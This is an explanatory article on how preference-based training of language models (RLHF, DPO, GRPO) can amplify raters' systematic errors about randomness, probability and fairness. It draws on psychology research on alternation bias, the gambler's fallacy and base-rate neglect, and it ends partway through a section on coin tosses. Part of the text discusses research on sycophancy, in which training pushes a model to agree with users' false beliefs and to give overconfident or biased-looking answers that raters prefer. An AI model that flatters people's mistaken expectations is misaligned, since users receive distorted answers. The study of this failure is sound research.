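# Training AI on human preferences where people misjudge randomness, probability and fairness

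## How preference feedback trains a model, and what it assumes about raters

Companies that build language models tune them partly on preference feedback, in which people, or models standing in for them, judge which of two answers to a request is better. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer. It is less suited to questions about chance, probability and fairness, because people often get these wrong and tend to err in the same direction.

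Suppose a user asks for ten random coin flips, and a rater must choose between HTHHTHTTHT and HHTTTHTHHH. The rater picks the first because it looks more mixed. Its outcome changes at seven of the nine steps, an alternation rate of 0.78, while the second changes at four, a rate of 0.44. A fair coin averages 0.5, but it produces either sequence with the same probability, 1 in 1,024, so the correct verdict is a tie. The rater's choice still enters the data as a win for the first sequence, as do the choices of other raters, most of whom also prefer sequences that alternate more. Training then makes the model more likely to produce sequences like the first.

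Tuned models are bad at giving random answers when asked. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the raters, from scoring one answer at a time, or from earlier training. All three explanations involve the same few stages of training.

### The stages of training

Training starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. For any request, it assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws its reply according to those probabilities. On its own, it makes a poor assistant. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?"

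Instruction tuning fixes this. Developers train the base model further on example requests paired with good answers, until it answers questions instead of extending the list. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write such answers for InstructGPT, the model whose recipe later developers built on.

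The same contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to one request, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. How a form records ties matters when raters judge coin flips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected comparisons of short video clips from Atari games and simulated robots. They let raters mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a win for each. Lambert describes some later projects that used an eight-point scale with no midpoint and reduced the result to a win or loss before training. A rater who knows that two coin sequences are equally random cannot record that on such a form.

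People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer that training requires, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores a single answer to a request. The model learns to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training text, so developers usually add a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the tuned model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model.

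One common variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning and fits the language model directly to the recorded pairs (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). Its loss function has the same ideal solution as the longer procedure, so what follows about that solution also applies to DPO.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adopted, has the model write several answers to one request. It then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Because of that division, a score difference of 0.02 between two kinds of answer affects training as strongly as a difference of 2, if the mix of answers in the group is the same.

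Preference feedback is now one part of a longer training process. According to Lambert, leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, and a growing share of the reinforcement learning uses rewards that code computes, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. Models also supply a good deal of the preference feedback, at less than a cent per judgement, compared with a dollar or more for a human judgement. The leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

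### What the reward model assumes about raters

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers need some assumption about how a rater's choice depends on the quality of the answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

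Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players is used to predict how often one beats the other.

The rationality parameter, $\beta$, sets how reliably raters pick the answer with the higher score. When $\beta$ is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, they approach perfect accuracy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a rater who labels a pair correctly 90% of the time and would do so 75% of the time if $\beta$ were halved.

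Developers typically set $\beta$ to one constant for all raters and all questions. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that this treats every departure from the true ranking as uniform random noise rather than bias, and they propose varying $\beta$ from case to case. The formula allows for mistakes, and for more of them when two answers are close in quality. But however careless raters are, as represented by a low $\beta$, the better answer still gets more than half of the expected votes as long as $\beta$ is above zero. The model therefore cannot represent a question on which most raters tend to prefer the worse answer.

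Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers uniformly at random, to account for occasional mistakes even on easy pairs. These random responses are equally likely to favor each answer, so they have no consistent direction either.

Now take a simpler request than ten flips: flip a coin once. The two answers are "heads" and "tails", and 55% of raters prefer "heads", for whatever reason. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Write $g$ for the score of "heads" minus the score of "tails", set $\beta$ to 1, and write $\sigma(g)$ for $1/(1+e^{-g})$, the share of raters that the model predicts will choose "heads". The average loss on this pair is

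$$L(g) = -0.55 \ln \sigma(g) - 0.45 \ln \sigma(-g)$$

and its slope is $\sigma(g) - 0.55$. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which is where the predicted share equals the observed one. That gives

$$g = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

So "heads" gets a score 0.20 higher than "tails". The formula can account for the extra five percentage points only by treating "heads" as the better answer.

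### Noise and systematic error

It helps to split the share of raters who prefer "heads" into three parts:

observed share = correct share + shared lean + random scatter

When two answers are equally good, the correct share of raters choosing each is 50%. The observed share varies around that figure by chance, depending on which raters took part and how carefully they read. For $n$ independent raters, the typical size of this variation is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 5 percentage points for 100 raters, half a point for 10,000 and a twentieth of a point for a million. Reducing the noise means paying for more labels, but enough labels will make it negligible. In the theory presented in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, the scaling law for clean labels also holds under Bradley–Terry noise, but it takes more comparisons to set in.

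A shared lean of 5 points stays at 5 points whether there are a hundred raters or a million. With a hundred, the lean is about as large as the scatter, so a cautious analyst might put a result of 55% down to luck. With 10,000, it is ten times the scatter. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise, but leaves it centred on 55% instead of 50%.

A small group of raters can make the whole pool lean toward one answer. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose to test the hypothesis that stress shifts raters' preference labels, but their algebra applies to any lean that a group of raters shares. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from people whose chance of choosing an answer has moved by $\delta$, the overall share of labels for that answer moves by $f\delta$. Suppose nine raters in ten choose between "heads" and "tails" at random,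 while the tenth always picks "heads". Then $f$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.5, and the pool votes 55% for "heads".

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish this lean from correlation between raters, which is easy to confuse with it. Raters who share an employer, a rulebook and a schedule may give correlated answers, which makes the estimate less precise. With clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each, 1,000 raters give an estimate only about as precise as 48 independent raters would. This correlation doesn't change the average lean, which persists even when every rater works alone.

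Researchers usually check the quality of ratings by measuring how often raters agree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. Measuring agreement is a fair way to detect carelessness, but it is close to useless for detecting shared errors, because raters who all make the same mistake still agree.

A pool of raters is a *systematically poor judge* of a question when the question has a right answer and the raters miss it in a predictable direction. If 55% of people prefer the shorter of two poems, there is no right answer to miss, and the developer wants to learn that preference. A tired rater who occasionally clicks the wrong button does miss a right answer, but these errors have no particular direction, so they average out. The ten-flip example meets both conditions, because the right answer is a tie and the votes lean towards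 alternation. The label applies only to a particular question, since someone can be an excellent judge of summaries and a systematically poor judge of coin sequences.

For the single coin flip, a model's replies are right or wrong only as a group, depending on whether they match the target distribution. This is the set of probabilities with which the model should give each answer over many requests, here half heads and half tails. Questions of fairness often have a right answer only after someone has chosen a standard, such as giving every applicant an equal chance.

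### What reinforcement learning does with a small gap

Reinforcement learning trains the model to get high scores, not to match the raters' proportions, so a five-point lean among raters may not stay that small in the tuned model. If the model simply copied its raters, it would say "heads" 55% of the time, and few users would notice.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however small the margin and even if the scores are perfectly accurate. For most requests, tuning is meant to pull the model strongly towards the best answer. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which nobody wants a model to assert in half of its replies. A request for a coin flip is an exception, because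 the user needs the model to answer heads about half the time and tails the other half.

With the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model at the start of this stage, $\pi$ is the tuned model, $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The KL term is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$. (Many papers write $\beta$ for the penalty weight, although it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use $\beta$ for its inverse.)

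This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e$ raised to the power of its score over the penalty weight, then divides by the total $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why $\pi^*$ is optimal, the objective can be rewritten in terms of it as $\lambda \ln Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi = \pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the scores as the evidence.

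With two possible answers, $Z$ cancels from the odds, so training multiplies the starting odds of "heads" by $e^{g/\lambda}$. The fitted gap $g$ was 0.20, and Rafailov and colleagues' experiments use a default penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, so the multiplier is $e^{2.007}$, or about 7.4. A model that starts at even odds ends at 7.4 to 1 and outputs "heads" about 88% of the time.

The same calculation for other leans and other penalty weights gives these final probabilities of "heads", always for a model that starts at 50%:

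| Raters who prefer "heads" | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 53% | 53% | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99% |

At a penalty weight of 1, the model reproduces its raters' preferences exactly. Lower weights exaggerate those preferences. At a weight of 0.1, a one-percentage-point lean among raters, which would take thousands of labels to detect, shifts the model by ten points.

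These figures describe an ideal optimum. In practice, one reward model must fit many pairs at once and will miss some of the gaps, developers stop training before it converges, and GRPO's rescaling changes the effective size of the gap. The 88% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any particular model.

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model to choose among several drafts. Shapira and colleagues find that this enlarges a bias in much the same way. In the coin example, the reward model chooses "heads" whenever at least one draft says it, however small the gap in score. If the language model starts at 50% and produces four drafts, the chosen answer is "heads" unless all four say "tails", so it is "heads" about 94% of the time.

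Shapira and colleagues wrote about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but two of their results hold for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. First, optimisation amplifies a bias but does not create it. If "heads" and "tails" had equal scores, their odds would not change. Second, the shift scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting probability of the trait. This product is largest at 50% and approaches zero as $p$ nears 0 or 1. With the same score gap and penalty weight, a model that starts at 1% "heads" rises only to 7%, while one that starts at 50% rises to 88%. A good starting model should give varied answers when asked for a random one, so a small error in the scores can do the most damage on these requests.

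## How people misjudge randomness and probability

The ten-flip example depends on the assumption that most raters would pick the sequence that alternates more often. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1950s with two kinds of experiment. In a production task, people make up a sequence that should pass for coin flips. In a judgement task, they say how random existing sequences seem. A rater who compares two answers is doing a judgement task, but most of the early evidence comes from production tasks.

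### Producing random sequences

*Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (Wagenaar, 1972) reviewed 15 experiments in which adults tried to produce a random series. Almost all the experimenters found systematic departures from chance, and most found too many alternations. The one experimenter who called people good randomisers had asked participants to stamp an X or an O on cards. Wagenaar suspected that bored participants kept the same stamp in hand, which would have added repetitions and hidden the usual excess of alternations.

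Wagenaar was still unimpressed with the field. Some experiments offered 2 symbols and others 26, the series ran from 20 to 2,520 items, and the groups ranged from 2 to 124 people. No two experiments differed in only one respect, so nobody could tell whether poor memory, boredom or a mistaken idea of chance caused people's errors.

The results look more consistent for sequences of two equally likely symbols. *Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997) collected average alternation rates from production experiments. They ranged from 0.56 to 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. This gap is too small to detect in a single sequence of 20 flips. Such a sequence has 19 steps, so a rate of 0.6 means about 11.4 changes instead of 9.5, and chance alone moves that count by about 2.2. The error shows up consistently, but only in averages over many sequences.

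Researchers now collect large numbers of made-up coin-flip sequences online. For *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), 537 people each wrote 50 strings of eight flips, knowing they would be paid only if an algorithm could not confidently tell their strings from a computer's. There are 256 possible strings, so in a sample of 26,850 a fair coin would produce each one about 105 times. Researchers can compare that figure with how often people wrote each string.

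Not every group alternates too much. Participants in *LT^2C^2* (2013) had an average alternation rate of 0.51, almost exactly the 0.5 expected by chance. They still used some short patterns more than others, perhaps because they balanced extra alternations with blocks of repeats. A correct alternation rate is only weak evidence of randomness. Falk and Konold's example, OOXXOOXX, changes at about half its steps but is completely predictable.

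People also favor some options when they make a single choice, with no earlier choice to alternate with. When an experimenter asks for any digit from 0 to 9, far more than one person in ten says 7. In 1976, Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka concluded that people want their answer to seem spontaneous, and that 7 seems the least obvious digit because it is odd, sits away from the ends and the middle, and has no multiples or factors in the range apart from 1. When the experimenters mentioned 7 as an example, fewer people chose it.

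Language models have picked up some of these habits. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, found that when models make up coin flips, they switch between heads and tails too often and produce too few long runs, often to a greater degree than people do.

### Judging random sequences

Falk and Konold point out that many people can recognise a scene they cannot draw, so someone who produces poor random sequences might still be a good judge of them. Wagenaar wanted experimenters to check this by showing people random and non-random series and asking them to pick out the random ones. Few had done so by 1972, and their results conflicted. One reported that people chose correctly but gave no data, and another got the same result with series so obviously patterned that the test was too easy. Three others, including Wagenaar, found that people could not identify the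 random series and tended to choose those that alternated too much.

Later experiments mostly support the three. In 1975 Falk asked 219 people to rate sequences of 21 symbols for randomness. The average rating peaked at an alternation rate of 0.6, and people rated a sequence with too many changes as more random than one with too few by the same amount. Another 341 people rated grids of black and white squares, with the same result. Grids whose colours changed about as often as chance predicts looked too clumpy to them, and they preferred a grid with a rate of 0.63.

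Falk and Konold repeated the test with 97 people, who scored each sequence from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to have come from flipping a fair coin. Sequences with rates of 0.6 and 0.7 got the highest scores. In most of the other judging experiments they collected, the favourite rate was between 0.57 and 0.65. In *The perception of randomness* (1991), Maya Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar similarly concluded from the whole literature that people see streaks in truly random series and expect shorter runs than chance produces. They added that production tasks suffer from further errors, which is a reason to trust the judging experiments more.

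A small minority of participants give every sequence the same rating, which Falk and Konold say is correct. If asked to choose between two sequences, these participants would mark a tie.

Falk and Konold describe a 1991 experiment in which Lisanby and Lockhead showed people strings that other people had made up, mixed with strings from a real random source. The judges called the human strings random significantly more often. This is a problem for preference feedback, because a model that gave truly random answers would tend to lose such a comparison to one that imitated a person.

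Long runs do much of the damage. Suppose someone flips a fair coin 20 times. To find the chance of a run of five or more, heads or tails, write down for each flip after the first whether it is the same as the one before or different. That gives 19 steps, each "same" half the time, and a run of five flips is four "sames" in a row. There are $2^{19}$, or 524,288, possible patterns of steps. The number that avoid four "sames" in a row follows the recurrence

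$$a_n = a_{n-1} + a_{n-2} + a_{n-3} + a_{n-4}$$

starting from 1, 2, 4 and 8 for zero to three steps. This reaches 283,953 at 19 steps. So 54% of sequences avoid a run of five, and 46% contain one.

If sequences changed at each step with probability 0.6, the rate people find most random, only 24% of them would contain such a run. At 0.7, only 9% would. A seemingly small preference for alternation therefore removes half or more of the long runs.

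Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, illustrate the difference with two sequences of 21 flips. This is how people often imagine a coin behaving:

THTHTTHTHHTTHTTHHTHTT

And this is a real one:

THTHTHHHHHTHHTTTTTHHT

The imagined sequence changes at 14 of its 20 steps and never has more than two of a kind in a row. The real one changes at 10 and has two runs of five. Many people would suspect that someone had tampered with the real coin.

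### Why alternation looks random

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1971 that people believe in a "law of small numbers". Under the law of large numbers, the share of heads settles near one half over many flips of a fair coin, but people expect the same of a handful of flips. Tversky and Kahneman found this error among professional researchers too. They asked 84 psychologists to imagine a significant result from 20 subjects and estimate the chance that 10 new subjects would yield a significant result on their own. The median answer was 85%, but the right answer is a little under 50%, because a sample half the size gives a much noisier result.

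The following year they generalized the idea, arguing that people judge how likely something is by how well it represents its source, a shortcut they called representativeness. They told 92 people that 72 families in a city had six children in the order girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl, and asked how many had the order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy. The two orders are about equally likely, but the second has too many boys to look random, and 75 of the 92 people gave a number below 72.

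For a sequence of flips, every short stretch must look representative, with roughly equal numbers of heads and tails in no obvious order. Falk and Konold accept this as a description but complain that it does not predict how large the error will be. One way to get a number out of it is to suppose that people balance heads and tails within a stretch of $n$ flips. Each flip then has $n/2$ opposites among the $n-1$ others, so neighbouring flips differ with probability

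$$\frac{n/2}{n-1}$$

When a series of coin flips has equal numbers of heads and tails, the chance that a flip differs from the one before it is 0.67 for four flips, 0.60 for six and 0.56 for ten. People who balanced heads and tails over about six flips would therefore make roughly the error that experimenters find. Kareev (1992), in *Not That Bad After All*, argued for a mechanism of this kind after testing 398 people in three age groups. The number of flips over which people balanced varied with age, in line with short-term memory capacity.

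Falk and Konold's own explanation is that people try to find a short description of a sequence and call it random when they fail. They had 80 people memorise sequences of 21 symbols. The sequences that took longest had alternation rates of 0.6 and 0.7, the same ones that other people had rated most random. Memorisation time and rated randomness had a correlation of 0.94, against 0.63 between rated randomness and a standard measure of how unpredictable each symbol is given the one before. (These correlations compare ten group averages, so they say little about any one person.)

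Their scoring rule shows why people err towards sequences that alternate too often. It counts one point for each run of identical symbols and two for each run of strict alternation, because "XO four times" takes more effort to track than "four Xs". In their materials, a sequence with an alternation rate of 0.2 scores 5 and one with a rate of 0.8 scores 7. Both rates are equally far from 0.5, but the second sequence is harder to describe and so looks more random. In *Regular and random judgements are not two sides of the same coin*, Gronchi and Sloman (2021) conclude that representativeness and difficulty of description both affect judgements of randomness.

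### The gambler's fallacy in professional decisions

The gambler's fallacy is the mistaken belief that a streak makes the opposite outcome more likely, so that after several heads in a row, tails seems due. Most of the older evidence comes from laboratories and gambling. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) looked for the fallacy in decisions by American asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. They reasoned that a professional who thinks good cases rarely come in streaks will expect each new case to be the opposite of the last one.

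American immigration courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and each judge hears them in order of arrival, so the decision on one applicant should be unrelated to the decision on the next. But in 150,357 decisions by 357 judges, a judge who had just granted asylum was 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant it to the next applicant. Many of these judges grant or refuse nearly everyone from certain countries, which leaves little room for an effect. When Chen and colleagues excluded such decisions and compared cases of the same type on the same day, the drop was 3.3 points. Judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two refusals. Overall, they grant only 29% of applications.

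The evidence on loan officers is cleaner because it comes from an experiment. Each officer reviewed six real, previously processed applications in random order, knowing that the decisions would not affect any actual borrower. Officers on a flat pay scheme, which did not penalise bad loans, were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had just approved one. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the difference was 23 points under flat pay and 5 points when pay depended on accuracy.

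The effect might not be a mistake, because most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, and an officer who worked this out would have had reason to expect a bad loan after a good one. But the experimenters had told the officers that the files came at random from a large pool. Officers who had worked out the mix should also have used it most when accuracy paid best, but the effect was weakest then.

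The most data comes from baseball umpires, who must call a pitch a strike or a ball if the batter does not swing. Cameras record where each pitch went. Across about 1.5 million calls, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike on a pitch in a given location if the previous call had been a strike. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious strikes and balls.

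Chen and colleagues cannot rule out a contrast effect, in which a case looks worse because the one before it was good, since this would produce the same decisions as the gambler's fallacy. They do present evidence against two other explanations, hidden quotas and umpires making up for an earlier harsh call.

The effect weakens with experience. It was stronger among judges with less than eight years on the bench, and it shrank over individual judges' careers. It was also weaker among older and more experienced loan officers. Chen and colleagues caution that experienced judges may still hold the same false belief about streaks but rely on it less because they are better at reading the case. That skill doesn't help a rater comparing two coin sequences, who has only the pattern to go on.

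The errors of judges and umpires would also do less harm in preference data than a bias toward alternating sequences. Those errors depend on the previous cases, so they largely cancel out if the developer shuffles the order of the pairs. Shuffling doesn't help with a rater who thinks HHHHH looks rigged, because that rater makes the same mistake in any order.

How an experimenter asks the question may also matter. In *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy* (2025), Xiang, Dorst and Gershman showed 750 people sequences of coloured balls. The fallacy appeared when participants had to name the next colour, but the researchers found no robust sign of it when participants stated a probability. In *Replication Report*, van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main results from the same data and agreed that the two kinds of answer differ, but they found strong evidence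 of the fallacy in the stated probabilities, and it grew with longer streaks. *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, a separate reanalysis, also disputes the original conclusion. The fallacy probably occurs with both kinds of answer, but a forced choice brings it out more, and raters usually make forced choices.

### The hot hand

Basketball fans seem to make the opposite mistake. They believe, as do players and coaches, that a player who has just scored several times is "hot" and more likely to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky compared this belief with records of real shots. The sequences of hits and misses looked much like flips of a coin with a fixed bias, and the researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

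Both beliefs can come from expecting chance to produce only short runs. Someone who expects this will predict that a coin will switch, and will look for a cause when a player's run lasts longer. The Psychonomic Society's *Waking sleeping numbers with your hot hand* describes research in which people's expectations depended on what they thought was producing the sequence and on what alternative they had in mind. Gilovich and colleagues also asked fans to classify sequences of 21 hits and misses. Fans most often chose "chance" for sequences with alternation rates of 0.7 or 0.8. When the rate was 0.5, 62% of fans classified the sequence as streak shooting.

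For three decades the hot hand was a standard example of human error. Then Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a mistake in the statistics, which they published in 2018. Researchers had taken each player's record, worked out the share of hits among shots that followed a streak of hits, and compared it with the share after a streak of misses. This seems harmless, but it underestimates the hot hand in any finite record. Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show why:

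| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of those that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 50% |
| HTH | 1 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 100% |
| THT | 1 | 0% |
| TTH | 0 | none to count |
| TTT | 0 | none to count |

The table has eight flips that follow a head, and half of them are heads, as expected. But the average of the six percentages is only 42%, because it gives HHH, which has two heads that follow a head, the same weight as HTH, which has none. An analyst who averages over sequences will therefore find that a fair coin appears less likely to land heads after a head.

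The bias is smaller in longer records but does not vanish. In 100 shots by a player with a constant 50% chance of scoring, the expected hit rate is about 8 percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses. Equal hit rates are therefore evidence for the hot hand, although the 1985 researchers took them as evidence against it. After correction for the bias, their controlled shooting experiment shows a difference of more than 10 percentage points in favour of the hot hand.

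Researchers still dispute how common and how large the hot hand is, and some later studies find it in only a few players. Believing in it is no longer a clear error. The fans did make a clear error in the classification task, where the sequences had known alternation rates and they still mistook ordinary chance for streakiness.

### The defence of human judgement

Several researchers think the literature's criticism of people's judgment is too harsh. Raymond Nickerson argued in a 2002 review that experimenters often gave vague instructions about a concept that experts themselves struggle to define. "Random" can describe a process, such as flipping a coin, or a pattern without order. A participant who prefers the messier of two sequences may be judging the pattern when the experimenter meant the process. This ambiguity explains some of the results, but not those of the 97 people whom Falk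 and Konold asked explicitly about flipping a fair coin.

Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren offered a more specific defence in 2009. People see only short series of flips, and some patterns are more likely than others to be missing from a short series. *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception* describes a window of, say, four flips that slides along a sequence of 20. HHHH and HHHT are equally likely at any given position, and each appears 1.06 times per sequence on average. But HHHH is absent from just over half of all sequences, and HHHT from only a quarter. HHHH is absent more often because its occurrences clump together. One more head after HHHH makes a second occurrence, whereas a second HHHT needs four new flips.

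People are right to feel that four heads in a row are less likely to appear at least once in a longer series of flips than three heads followed by a tail. They would be wrong to conclude that tails is due after three heads, because the chance is still one half. They would also be wrong to think one complete ten-flip sequence more likely than another, because each can occur only once in ten flips and so cannot clump.

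Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*, tested the idea by giving people experience of long sequences. Their alternation rates then fell to 0.5, in production and in judgement alike. This counts against the theory that limited memory forces people to alternate, since their memories had not improved. It also suggests that the error comes from a reasonable reading of short records. The three-flip table makes the same point, because someone who learned about coins by averaging over many short sequences would conclude that they tend to switch. The raters who judge a model's answers have mostly had that kind of experience, however, so the defence explains their error without removing it from the data. (Whether exposure or training can correct raters is a question for the section on expert raters.)

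Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum start from what a judgement of randomness is for. In daily life, people rarely need the probability of a sequence given a fair coin. They need to know whether chance or something else produced what they see. On this view, the randomness of a sequence $x$ is

$$\log \frac{P(x \mid \text{chance})}{P(x \mid \text{some regular process})}$$

Five heads in a row are evidence that a coin has two heads, because a two-headed coin always gives that result and a fair coin gives it with a probability of 1 in 32. HHTHT would rule out a two-headed coin. Someone who thinks that one coin in a thousand has two heads should still put the chance of a two-headed coin at only about 3% after five heads, and at about 51% after ten.

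The formula can also explain why people prefer alternation when judging randomness. Suppose that the regular processes people meet tend to repeat themselves, for instance by giving the same outcome as last time in 70% of cases. Each change in a sequence then multiplies the odds that it came from chance by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, while each repetition multiplies them by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A sequence that changes more often than coin flips typically do is therefore better evidence of a coin than a typical sequence is, unless people start to suspect deliberate alternation.

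In *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, Dorst (2024) defends the gambler on related grounds. Dorst considers ideal reasoners who do not know whether a process is streaky, switchy or independent, and who then watch data from an independent one. They rule out the streaky hypotheses faster than the switchy ones, so until they have seen enough data to tell which kind of process it is, most of them expect too many switches.

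Both arguments excuse people's judgements only when the source of a sequence is in doubt. A user who asks a model for ten fair coin flips has already said what the source should be. Training on such judgements makes the problem worse, because it changes the source to produce what people take as evidence of randomness. A model that learns to switch between heads and tails 60% of the time seems more like a fair coin to its raters, but a fair coin switches only 50% of the time.

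The last defence is that people randomise better when they benefit from it. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu reported in 1992 that people produced more random sequences in a competitive game than under ordinary instructions, which gave the usual alternation rate of 0.59. In a game such as matching pennies, one player wins if both show the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ, so an opponent can exploit any habit. Falk and Konold describe a 1994 follow-up with the same outcome and suggest that competition keeps players from dwelling on their own earlier choices. Part of the error in production tasks therefore comes from motivation and method. This defence doesn't extend to judging randomness, because the game doesn't require players to recognise it and no opponent gains when a rater prefers the wrong sequence.

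### Errors about probability

Raters also judge answers that contain forecasts, risks and explanations, and representativeness misleads people there too. The best-known case is the conjunction fallacy. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so for any two claims

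$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Critics reply that some participants take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, or take "probable" to mean plausible. The wording clearly matters, since fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Yet the fallacy also appeared among professional forecasters who each saw only one option. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations, and another estimated the chance of both that and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates. Adding a plausible story to a prediction can therefore make it look more likely to a rater, although added details cannot make it more likely.

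Base-rate neglect is the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging new evidence. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. They had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. Of 1,000 people, one is ill and about 50 of the healthy ones test positive. If the test catches every real case, the answer is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95%. Raters like these would prefer a model that answered "95%" to one that answered "2%".

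People like confident forecasts. In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone had participants compare two imaginary advisers who gave probabilities that various shares would rise. One adviser's probabilities matched how often the shares did rise, and the other's were more extreme than the results justified. Participants tended to prefer the second adviser and to think that one knew more.

Checking each forecast against the outcome would not necessarily fix this. Suppose it rains on 70% of days with a certain kind of weather, and one forecaster always says 70% for such days while another always says 95%. Over many days, the first has the lower average squared error, 0.21 against 0.27. But on each rainy day, 95% is closer to the outcome than 70%, so a rater who compared the two forecasts one day at a time would pick the overconfident one on 70% of days.

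## What people count as fair, and the case for giving them what looks random

A fair process can produce a result that looks unfair. If two friends toss a coin for a spare concert ticket, the process is fair because they have equal chances, even though one of them gets nothing. It is still fair if the same friend wins the next three tosses, but the result looks lopsided. A rater usually sees only the result. Even people who know the odds judge a draw partly on other grounds, such as who tossed the coin and whether a coin toss should decide the matter at all.

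### Coin tosses as a way to decide

In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) asked Dutch students about a hospital with one free intensive care unit and two critically injured patients, a man of 32 and a woman of 69, hurt in a car crash the man caused. One doctor would save the woman because the crash was the man's fault, and another would save the man because he has longer to live. Of the students who judged these arguments, 59% found them equally strong, but only 17% of those who had to decide what to do would flip a coin. Students objected less when little was at stake, and 52% accepted a coin flip for two friends who could not choose between a play and a concert.

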